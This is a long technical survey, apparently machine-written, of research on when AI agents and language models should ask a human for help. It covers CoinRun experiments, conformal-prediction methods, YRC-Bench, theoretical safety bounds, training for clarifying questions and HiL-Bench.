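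Singi and colleagues also trained and tested each agent on the same maze. The slippery floor and the limited view were there from the start, so the agent had plenty of data about where things could go wrong. CoinRun offers no such data, because a trained agent gets the coin on nearly every training level. The estimated variance should therefore be low almost everywhere, and nothing in training would make it rise when the coin is moved. An agent penalized for each request would therefore learn not to ask.

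### A guarantee from conformal prediction

Rules based on confidence, novelty or variance need a threshold, which designers usually set partly by guesswork. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that derives the threshold from an error rate the designers choose. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that get their plans from a language model. Someone might tell such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a confidence.

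Their system, KnowNo, first needs a calibration set of $N$ example scenarios for which somebody has marked the right option. For each example, it calculates one minus the model's confidence in that option. It puts these scores in order and takes the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. Call this score $\hat q$. In a new scenario $x$, the robot forms the *prediction set*

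$$C(x)=\{y:\ f(x)_y\ge 1-\hat q\},$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the confidence in option $y$. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, for instance, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.7. The set then includes every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.10, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave.

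If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the 400 examples, the set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This is because the new scenario's score is equally likely to fall in any position among all 401, so it has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of being within the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are badly wrong, but the sets would be larger and the robot would ask for help more often.

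If the person always picks the right option when the set contains it, the robot fails only when the set leaves it out, so it completes at least 85% of tasks. This figure is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. Ren and colleagues also give a version for the one calibration set the designers have. To be 99% sure of completing 85% of tasks with 400 calibration examples, designers have to calibrate for about 89%.

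In a plan with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent samples. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole plan as a single sample and score it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They then apply the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the entire plan. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

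A high success target makes the sets large and the questions frequent. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, address this by training the language model with the prediction sets in mind. Let δ be the current threshold on confidence, $p_y$ the confidence in the correct action and $p_{\max}$ the highest confidence in any other action. To the usual cross-entropy loss, they add a penalty proportional to

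$$\mathbf{1}(p_y\ge\delta)\,\max(p_{\max}-\delta,\,0).$$

If δ is 0.3 and the correct action scores 0.5 while its strongest rival scores 0.4, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the rival out of the set. If the correct action scores only 0.2, there is no penalty, and training first concentrates on getting the answer right. In practice, a smooth function replaces the sudden jump at δ. The algorithm recalculates δ at intervals as the model changes.

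Wang and colleagues found that an earlier loss of this type could stop a small model from learning at all when the model was both wrong and overconfident. Their version of the loss led to fewer requests for help than other training methods, and it still worked in tests on real robots with tasks and surroundings unlike those used for calibration. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other recent approaches, including one that revises plans against explicit assumptions and one that combines uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about the whole trajectory.

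The same survey notes that KnowNo's guarantee is *marginal* and assumes *exchangeability*. Marginal means that the success rate is an average over scenarios, so if 5% of a robot's tasks are of an unusual kind, it can fail all of them and still meet a 90% target. Exchangeability means, roughly, that the calibration examples and the new scenario could swap places without changing the probabilities. A distribution shift violates this assumption. Good results on unfamiliar tasks, like those of Wang and colleagues, are therefore evidence about those tasks and not a consequence of the theorem.

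Suppose designers calibrated a CoinRun agent on its training levels, where running right is correct and the policy always assigns it a probability of at least 0.98. The threshold would be 0.98 or higher. If the policy were just as confident when running past a displaced coin, the prediction set could contain only the wrong action, and the agent would not ask for help. Calibrating on levels with displaced coins would restore the guarantee. But the policy often assigns the correct move a very low probability on those levels, so the threshold would have to be very low, and the agent would probably ask at almost every step.

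### The CoinRun help experiment

Trinh and colleagues used an agent with this fault to test rules for when to ask for help. They trained it with PPO on ordinary CoinRun levels, then ran it on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The mentor was a second PPO agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, it took the mentor's action for that time step. Each experiment covered 1,000 randomly generated levels.

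Because the right penalty for asking varies so much between applications, they did not include one in the reward. They varied the threshold for each rule and compared the rules at the same *ask rate*, the share of time steps on which the agent asks. They recorded each signal throughout the training levels and used its percentiles as thresholds. For example, with the threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks whenever that probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps.

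Five of the rules used the policy's output: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the sampled action, that action's logit, and the entropy. With each of these rules, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even at low ask rates, and the five did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and seldom asked when it reached the coin.

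The ask rates suggest that displacing the coins did not make the policy much less confident overall. A threshold at the 20th percentile gives an ask rate of 20% on the training levels by construction, and the rate on the test levels was also almost exactly 20%. A large drop in confidence should have raised it. This is only a rough check, because the mentor's help also changed which states the agent reached, but it fits with what the agent did at the coin.

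The policy might become uncertain at the wall because, in training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin there. A level that continues after the agent reaches the wall is therefore new even to a policy that ignores coins, whereas running past a coin looks like running past anything else. Asking at the wall still helped, presumably because the mentor could lead the character back. Asking there would have been too late in a task where the mistake was irreversible.

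Trinh and colleagues then tried two Deep SVDD detectors. One scored the raw image, and the other scored the *latent* features, the activity in the next-to-last layer of the policy's network. The latent detector did clearly better than the raw-image detector. The raw-image detector did only slightly better than the action-based rules, perhaps because the coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

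An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did about as well as either detector and significantly better than the action-based rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it benefited from getting help early and in the middle of a level, before it had made a mistake.

Random asking is hard to beat because it is likely to get the agent some advice near the coin. As a rough estimate, an agent that spends ten steps there and asks on 10% of steps has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of asking at least once. One piece of advice near the coin may not be enough to reach it, but an agent that asks only at the wall gets no advice there. The latent detector also spread its questions over the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those questions and the appearance of a coin. Its good score is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything relevant.

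### Why the agent did not ask at the coin

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two more policies directly on the test levels. At each step, these policies chose only between the original agent's move and the mentor's. One received the raw image, and the other received the original agent's latent features. They are benchmarks rather than practical solutions because designers seldom have the deployment levels in advance.

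Both did far better than every other rule. They even did better than the mentor playing alone, so the original agent's moves must sometimes have been better than the mentor's. They reached these results in different ways.

| Input to the policy that decides when to ask | Ask rate with a coin in view | Ask rate with no coin in view |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Original agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

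The policy learned to ask when there was a coin in the middle of the level if its input was the raw image. When it was given the latent features instead, its questions did not seem to depend on the coin's position. It tended to ask near ledges, about whether to jump and how far. The coin was on a ledge in many of the training levels, so asking there was a good strategy for a policy that could not detect coins.

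This is the main evidence for Trinh and colleagues' diagnosis that the original agent's internal state did not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the latent features might have contained some trace of the coin that PPO failed to find. But training would have rewarded the second policy for using such a trace, and it learned to ask for help at ledges instead.

The diagnosis explains why rules based on the agent's confidence or latent features did badly. An ask action helps only if the agent can detect that it needs help, and moving the coin apparently changed nothing that these rules could measure. Language models also have trouble detecting when they need help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents' scores fell from 75–89% with full information to 4–24% when the agents had to detect ambiguities themselves.

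Giving the rule access to the coin isn't enough either. The raw-image detector and the better of the two trained policies received the same images, with the coin visible. The detector had learned what was unusual, while the policy had learned from reward on the test levels when asking was worthwhile. The policy that asked at ledges had also learned this from reward, and it did well without detecting coins. A useful rule therefore needs some signal that correlates with the need for help, and designers may not know which signal that is until they have seen the agent fail.

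### YRC-Bench

CoinRun is one game with one type of failure, so Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *YRC-Bench*, to compare rules more broadly. They call the problem YRC-0. YRC stands for yielding and requesting control, and the zero means that the agent has no contact with the expert during training. A *coordination policy* decides at each step whether the novice or the expert acts. It can use the current observation and the novice's internal state, but has no access to the expert's workings.

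Unlike Trinh and colleagues, they charge for help. In the preprint version of the paper, Danesh and colleagues define the reward at step $t$ as

$$r_t(\alpha)=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

when the expert acts, and as $R(s_t,a_t)$ alone when the novice does. $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and α sets the price of help on a scale from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.2, and at an α of 0.5 each step of help costs 0.1. When α is 1, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about zero.

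Since different users would set different penalties for asking, the benchmark calculates the average total reward at six values of the penalty, α, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A policy that never asks earns the same reward at every α. The reward of a policy that always asks falls linearly from the expert's full return to zero as α rises, so its area over the whole range is about half that return. By this measure, a novice that earns less than half as much as the expert would score higher by always asking than by never asking.

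Choosing a threshold is difficult when neither the expert nor the test tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues address this by simulating the test setting. The training tasks stand in for the test tasks, the fully trained novice for the expert, and a novice with less training for the fully trained one. They try a range of thresholds in this simulation and keep the one that scores best.

The rehearsal does need a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do in deployment, so that the weakened version can be made to do about as badly. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not get a close enough match, and the rehearsal had done poorly in many of those, so the published results come from the cases that suit it.

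Those results cover 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments. Three environments are simple grid worlds, 11 are video games from the same collection as CoinRun, and five are robot-arm tasks. The experts are PPO agents trained on the test tasks or, for the robot arm, hand-written programs. Methods tuned in the rehearsal scored best in 14 of the 19 environments, ahead of fixed rules such as always asking, never asking or deciding by coin toss at every step.

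No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, was among the strongest methods and beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. In three environments, some rules based on confidence or anomaly detection came close to the best achievable score. One was a grid world with deadly lava, where safe moves were clearly different from risky ones. On the robot-arm tasks, all the methods fell well short of the best achievable score.

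To find out what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part at a time. First they chose among the same candidate rules using the real expert and test tasks instead of the rehearsal. This made little difference in most environments, although CoinRun was an exception. Then they replaced the candidate rules with neural-network policies trained with PPO on the test tasks, which improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

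Danesh and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is the narrow class of policies, since each rule reduces the situation to a single number and compares it with a threshold. That is plausible, but the replacement policies were richer and had also practised on the test tasks with the real expert. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages, so a richer policy trained without the expert might gain much less.

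In 15 of 19 environments, policies trained on the test tasks did better when they received the raw observation than when they received only the novice's features or action probabilities. This extends well beyond one game Trinh and colleagues' finding that an agent trained only to do a task alone often doesn't develop internal signals that show when it needs help. The advantage of raw observations was smaller in the grid worlds, where the observations are simple and the novice's features already contain most of the relevant information.

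The two studies found different simple rules to be better. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the latent detector beat the action-based rules. In the benchmark, rules based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of 19 environments. This may be partly because Danesh and colleagues used the detector's default settings. The type of distribution shift also matters. The benchmark's version of CoinRun makes the levels harder instead of moving the coin. A novice may well become less confident when it faces an unfamiliar jump, even though it does not when it runs past a coin.

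The rehearsal has a similar bias. It favours rules that catch a lack of skill, because that is why a weakened novice fails. An agent that has learned the wrong goal pursues it skilfully, and a half-trained copy of that agent gives little indication of how the fully trained one will fail.

Both studies used simulated mentors, which answered every request immediately and could not be annoyed by interruptions. This especially favors random asking, because an agent that asks at random on 10% of steps would ask about 100 times on a CoinRun level that runs to the 1,000-step limit, mostly when it is far from the coin.

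## What can be proved about an agent that may ask

In CoinRun, an agent that asks too late can sometimes still go back for the coin. Other mistakes can't be undone, and designers would like a proof that the agent asks before making them. Any such proof has to deal with a problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it earns 1 point per step, and the other to a state where it earns 0. It can never leave either state, and it has no information about which action is which. In a task of a million steps, an agent that chooses wrongly loses 999,999 points, and one that chooses by coin toss loses half that on average.

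An agent can't learn to avoid fatal actions by trial and error, because it finds out which action is fatal only by taking it. Kosoy (2019) makes this argument in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two environments that are identical except that the safe and fatal actions are swapped. An algorithm has seen the same thing in both before its first move, so it chooses that move the same way in both and does badly in at least one.

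Thorough exploration can lead an agent to destroy or incapacitate itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents guaranteed to approach the best achievable reward in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing every course of action, since an untested one might be better. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to break itself.

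Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some work assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that somebody resets it at regular intervals. Some judges the agent only from the state it has ended up in, so an agent trapped in a terrible state counts as doing perfectly well if no action there is better than any other. Other work gives the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid such mistakes, such as a list of the fatal actions.

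A mentor who knows the right action can solve the problem by answering one question, provided that the answer arrives before the agent acts. A recorded comparison of the two outcomes would also have worked, if both had been recorded. But a long task may contain many such choices, and an agent that asks about all of them leaves every one to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that both the agent's average regret relative to the mentor and its ask rate shrink to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

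### Propose, measure, ask, store

Their algorithm describes each state by $n$ numbers, so that it can measure the distance between two states. It also keeps a store of states in which the mentor has answered, together with the answers. At each step:

1. A default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the answer.
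4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose a single number describes the state and ε is 0.05. The mentor has answered "left" at 0.30 and "right" at 0.34. At 0.33, the default learner proposes left. The nearest "left" answer is 0.03 away, so the agent goes left without asking. At 0.38, the learner proposes left again. The answer at 0.34 is within ε, but it was "right", and the nearest "left" is 0.08 away, so the agent asks. Whatever the mentor answers, the agent will ask less often around 0.38 in future.

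The default learner is a weighted vote among many candidate policies. To improve it, the agent also asks the mentor on a random fraction $k/T$ of familiar steps, where $k$ is a budget of questions. After each check, every candidate that disagreed with the mentor keeps 37% of its weight relative to the others. The agent still takes its proposed action on these steps, even if the mentor contradicted it. A practical version would presumably follow the mentor's answer, but the proof doesn't require this.

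### Why similar states matter

Stored answers are useful only if advice for one state is roughly right for its neighbours. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Let $m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ does not cause a catastrophe, meaning a mistake that the agent can never make up for. There must be a constant $L$ such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

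$$\big|\,p(s,m(s))-p(s,m(s'))\,\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

The left side compares taking the mentor's action for this state with taking the one for the other state. If $L$ is 1 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the other state's action raises the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

Whether this holds depends on how the numbers describe the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size would violate the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the description itself, but it needs to know how far away the nearest relevant answer is.

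### Three reductions

The proof starts from a standard result and extends it three times, each time to a harder problem.

It begins with a learner that finds out the correct action after every step. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies with complexity $d$, some such learner makes at most about $d\log T$ mistakes. For a task with two actions, $d$ can be the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. This version also requires that the states not concentrate too heavily in any small region. A second version drops that requirement but uses a stricter measure of complexity.

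The first reduction limits the feedback. If the learner gets answers on only about $k$ randomly chosen steps, it makes at most about $(T/k)\,d\log k$ mistakes.

The next reduction limits the added risk of catastrophe. The agent follows a proposal without asking only if the mentor chose the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one. Each mistake therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe, and the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. This familiarity check makes the agent ask more questions, but their number is also limited. When the agent asks about an unfamiliar state, the mentor either contradicts the proposal or confirms it. Contradictions are few because each one is a mistake by the learner, and the learner makes few mistakes. After a confirmation, the agent stores a state more than ε away from every earlier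 one with the same answer, and only about $(D/\varepsilon)^n$ such states fit into the space, where $D$ is the greatest distance between the states the agent meets.

The last reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. An agent can earn less than the mentor because it acts worse in the states it reaches, or because it reaches worse states. Plaut and colleagues bound both losses by applying local generalization to rewards and to transitions between states. If the total in the previous reduction is at most δ, the reward lost over the whole task is at most $(T+1)\delta$. Since δ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, the average loss per step does too.

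### The bounds

Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on $d$, $D$ and how concentrated the states are, the results are

$$\text{added risk}\lesssim L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}},\qquad \text{regret}\lesssim L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},\qquad \text{questions}\lesssim T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

With two dimensions, a million steps and $L=1$, the threshold is 0.01 and the agent asks roughly 100,000 questions. It makes about ten mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most about 0.1.

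It matters that the bound covers the total risk over the whole task. An average risk of one in a thousand per step sounds small, but over a million steps it makes a catastrophe practically certain. To keep the total down, the designers have to use a smaller threshold for an agent that will run for longer. (A standard technique, which restarts the algorithm with ever longer horizons, removes the need to know $T$ in advance.)

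The agent never observes a reward or a probability of catastrophe, only the mentor's answers. Its behavior therefore can't depend on how catastrophe is defined, and the same run satisfies the safety bound for every definition that fits local generalization. But the bounds only compare the agent with its mentor, and if the mentor would have chosen Hell, the agent will too.

The ask rate falls to zero eventually, but the number of dimensions determines how soon.

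| Dimensions $n$ | Ask rate over a million steps | Steps needed for an ask rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{4}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{6}$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

At a thousand decisions a second, $10^{22}$ steps would take about 300 billion years. With the stated settings, an agent with ten dimensions checks 53% of even its familiar steps at random, so these figures are not high merely because the proof is cautious. The safety bound is also weak at realistic lengths. Restoring the logarithm and setting all the other constants to 1 gives a bound of 1.4 on the added risk for two dimensions and a million steps, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 0.1 only after more than $10^{15}$ steps.

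Computing the vote is another obstacle, because the standard bound on the number of candidate policies is about $10^{76}$ for a million steps and $d=10$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Designers can borrow its structure, in which the agent follows a learned policy but checks each proposed action against past answers for the same action. They would have to set the threshold and the rate of random checks by experiment, which gives up the guarantee. They would also need to describe the situation in very few dimensions.

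### When rare questions cannot be safe

The positive result depends on the mentor's behaviour following a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without this condition an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or, in the worst case, become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor never makes a mistake and local generalization holds.

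Their proof uses a task in which the state is a random point between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into $f$ equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its chance of catastrophe rises slightly, to $L/(2f)$, in the middle. An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so in a section where it has never asked, the agent can only guess and is wrong half the time.

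The proof works by choosing $f$, the number of sections, to be well above the number of questions but well below the number of steps. Suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions in a million steps, $L$ is 1, and there are 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never get a question. A wrong action carries an average risk of one in 400,000, and the agent takes roughly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 29%. If the agent instead runs for $10^{12}$ steps and asks $10^{8}$ questions, with $10^{10}$ sections, each wrong action is far less risky, but the agent takes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about four in a million.

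This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the mentor's policy in this task is a list of $f$ unrelated coin tosses, so the complexity $d$ equals $f$ and grows without limit. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, but the number of mistakes stays small only if the mentor's policy has a learnable pattern. The earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues shows that a learnable pattern is not enough on its own either, if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, however familiar the state.

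That paper also contains an earlier form of the algorithm, which had a slightly better safety bound but asked more questions. Over a million steps, it would ask about 25% of the time with two dimensions and 72% with ten. It covered only avoiding catastrophe, which an agent can sometimes achieve by doing nothing useful, and left reward as an open problem.

### Earlier guarantees

Kosoy's agent can ask far less often because it starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, since the theorem assumes that the advisor takes only safe actions. If not,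 the agent lets the advisor act, and the outcome helps the agent rule out hypotheses.

For an agent that plans about $H$ steps ahead, the regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of questions as $H^{1/4}$. With $H$ at a million, that is about 32 questions, not counting constants that grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. The agent approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor takes the best action only occasionally, because the agent knows the reward function and uses the advisor mainly to find out what is safe. An agent that always deferred to a safe but aimless advisor could keep earning little reward.

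Maillard, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, use a different form of help. Their agent specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when something else, perhaps a simulator, carries it out. In a large class of environments, the regret grows as $\sqrt T$ and the number of recorded steps only as $\log T$. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that the bound includes a factor that depends on the environment and that the bound grows in proportion to the number of states. In the worst case, both regret and requests can grow as fast as $T$.

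The pessimism used with recorded comparisons also works for an agent that can ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to each world-model in a possibly infinite list. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 99%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. The mentor acts if, under the two drawn models, the mentor would exceed the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

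In the limit, this agent does at least as well as its mentor from wherever it finds itself, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It also has an unusual safety property. Take any event $E$ that has never happened and that is not too hard to compute. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

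where $w$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model and $c_E$ is a constant for the event. If $w$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, a β of 0.99999 keeps this probability below 1%.

The proof relies on a world-model that is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two models, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the zero-reward model into account. Nobody has to define $E$ or even think of it. However, the same reasoning makes the agent avoid unprecedented good events. The calculation is also intractable unless the list of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter don't show how quickly the agent's performance catches up with the mentor's.

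| | What the help consists of | Main restriction | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | An advisor acts for one step | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions | Approaches the best possible reward |
| Maillard and colleagues | A record of the agent's chosen policy in action | Finitely many states | Low regret in favourable environments |
| Cohen and Hutter | A mentor acts for one step | Intractable in general | Matches the mentor eventually, at no known rate |
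| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor names an action | An exact distance between states, few dimensions | Approaches the mentor's reward at a known rate |

### Coverage or a mentor

Guarantees for offline learning require the recordings to cover the behaviour of a good policy. Plaut and colleagues need no recordings, because their agent asks for help during the task whenever it reaches a state that is not close to one it has already asked about.

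These guarantees depend on different assumptions. A mentor has to be available at every step, answer before the agent acts, and follow a fixed policy from a class the agent knows. The agent must observe the whole state and measure familiarity without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this last condition to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built one, and the detectors tested in CoinRun were far from perfect. If the description of a state leaves out the coin, a level with the coin moved to a new place can look the same as a level with no coin in that place. The distance between the two states is then zero although the right actions differ, so no value of $L$ satisfies the assumption when the wrong action is harmful.

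Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with an empty store. They expect that starting with recorded data instead would spare it from covering the whole space with questions and could improve the bounds significantly. They have not proved this, but the algorithm's structure suggests that a dense store would allow a smaller threshold without extra questions. Each mistake would then do less damage, so the agent could check familiar steps less often.

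The recordings would have to show what the mentor does in each state. Comparisons don't show this directly, since a person can prefer the better of two bad moves. The measure of distance would matter even more than before. An agent whose recordings cover the ordinary CoinRun levels would still ask for help when the coin is displaced, provided the measure takes the coin into account. If the measure ignores the coin, each additional recording makes more of the new levels look familiar, and the agent asks less.

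## Training language-model agents to ask questions

Plaut and colleagues' agent decides when to ask by a fixed rule, which measures how far its situation is from earlier ones. Such a distance is hard to define between two requests written in English, so developers mostly try to train language models to ask. They can write training tasks that leave out essential information, much as AssistanceZero's training hid the goal, so that a model does well only if it asks. However, most language models have already learned from human comparisons, which may have taught them to avoid asking questions.

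### Why a question can lose to an answer

Suppose five people type the same question about football into a chatbot. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. The chatbot could give a full answer about American football or ask which sport the person means. In an ordinary comparison, each person rates these two replies without seeing what would come next. The three who meant American football choose the answer because it gives them the information they wanted and the question gives them none. Even if the other two choose the question, the answer wins by three votes to two. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes would score the answer about 0.4 higher, and training would push the chatbot towards answering at once.

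Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models often guess what an ambiguous request means. Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar argument. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare how many questions a model asks before and after it learns from comparisons of single replies, which would be a direct test.

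They cite two related findings. A model's probabilities tend to match how often it is right, but less closely after preference training. Training on single replies also seems to encourage overconfident wording. An overconfident model has less reason to ask questions, but neither finding is about asking them.

### Judging a question by what it leads to

When a reply is a question, Zhang and colleagues have the rater answer it, read the model's next reply, and then judge the whole exchange. In the football example, the question could now lead all five people to the answer they wanted, while the direct answer would satisfy only three. The label for this pair of replies would therefore switch to favor the question.

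In general, a reply's score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i=y_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expected, and $\hat y_i$ is the answer that user ended up with. Ties go to the direct answer. If the chatbot handled the clarifications badly and still satisfied only three people, the label would favour answering at once. The label therefore depends on what this particular model can do with a clarification, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous. But the rule puts almost no price on the user's time, since a question wins if it satisfies even one more person.

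The experiments used factual questions from Google searches, with simulated users in place of raters. Each simulated user expected one of the answers human annotators had found. The model was then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, which measure how well the answers users received matched the ones they expected.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
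|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-reply labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, later-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, no preference training | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, later-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The single-reply labels came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons. The system trained on later-turn labels scored four to six points higher than the one trained on single-reply labels. Both systems always ask a question, so this result shows that single-reply labels are a poor guide to which question to ask, but not that they stop a model from asking.

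The systems that can choose whether to ask give better evidence that comparisons can teach a model to ask questions. With Llama 2, later-turn labels raised the share of requests that led to a question from 12% to 56%. But the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. Its choices matched human judgements of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. Random asking also scored 23.4 on F1, close to the model's 24.3, and it was hard to beat in CoinRun too.

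One result suggests that the simulated users helped too much. On questions that annotators considered unambiguous, always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which played the users in the tests, knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it, which a real person asking a factual question usually can't do.

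Real raters could use the same procedure, but it would take them longer. The experiments compared six candidate questions with one direct answer, so a rater would need to hold six short conversations to label one request.

### HiL-Bench

Any ambiguity in a search query is there from the start, but a programmer may discover only halfway through a job that the instructions leave something out. HiL-Bench, which Elfeki and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask about them. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Experts took the tasks from existing benchmarks and introduced 1,131 gaps, three to five per task.

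In 42% of the gaps, a necessary detail is missing. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, which different users might define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern Californian schools that names southern ones. Every gap has one exact resolution, which the agent should not be able to guess or find in the files. Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model did well on once it had the missing information.

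Agents discover most gaps only as they work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% from the task description alone.

To ask for help, the agent sends a question to a tool called *ask_human*. A fixed language model, Llama 3.3 70B, runs the tool using a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets a gap on the list, the tool returns the missing detail. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve only one gap.

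The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

$$P=\frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{questions asked}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{gaps in the task}},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the *precision* and $R$ is the *recall*. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. The agent fails the task in both cases, because every gap is essential.

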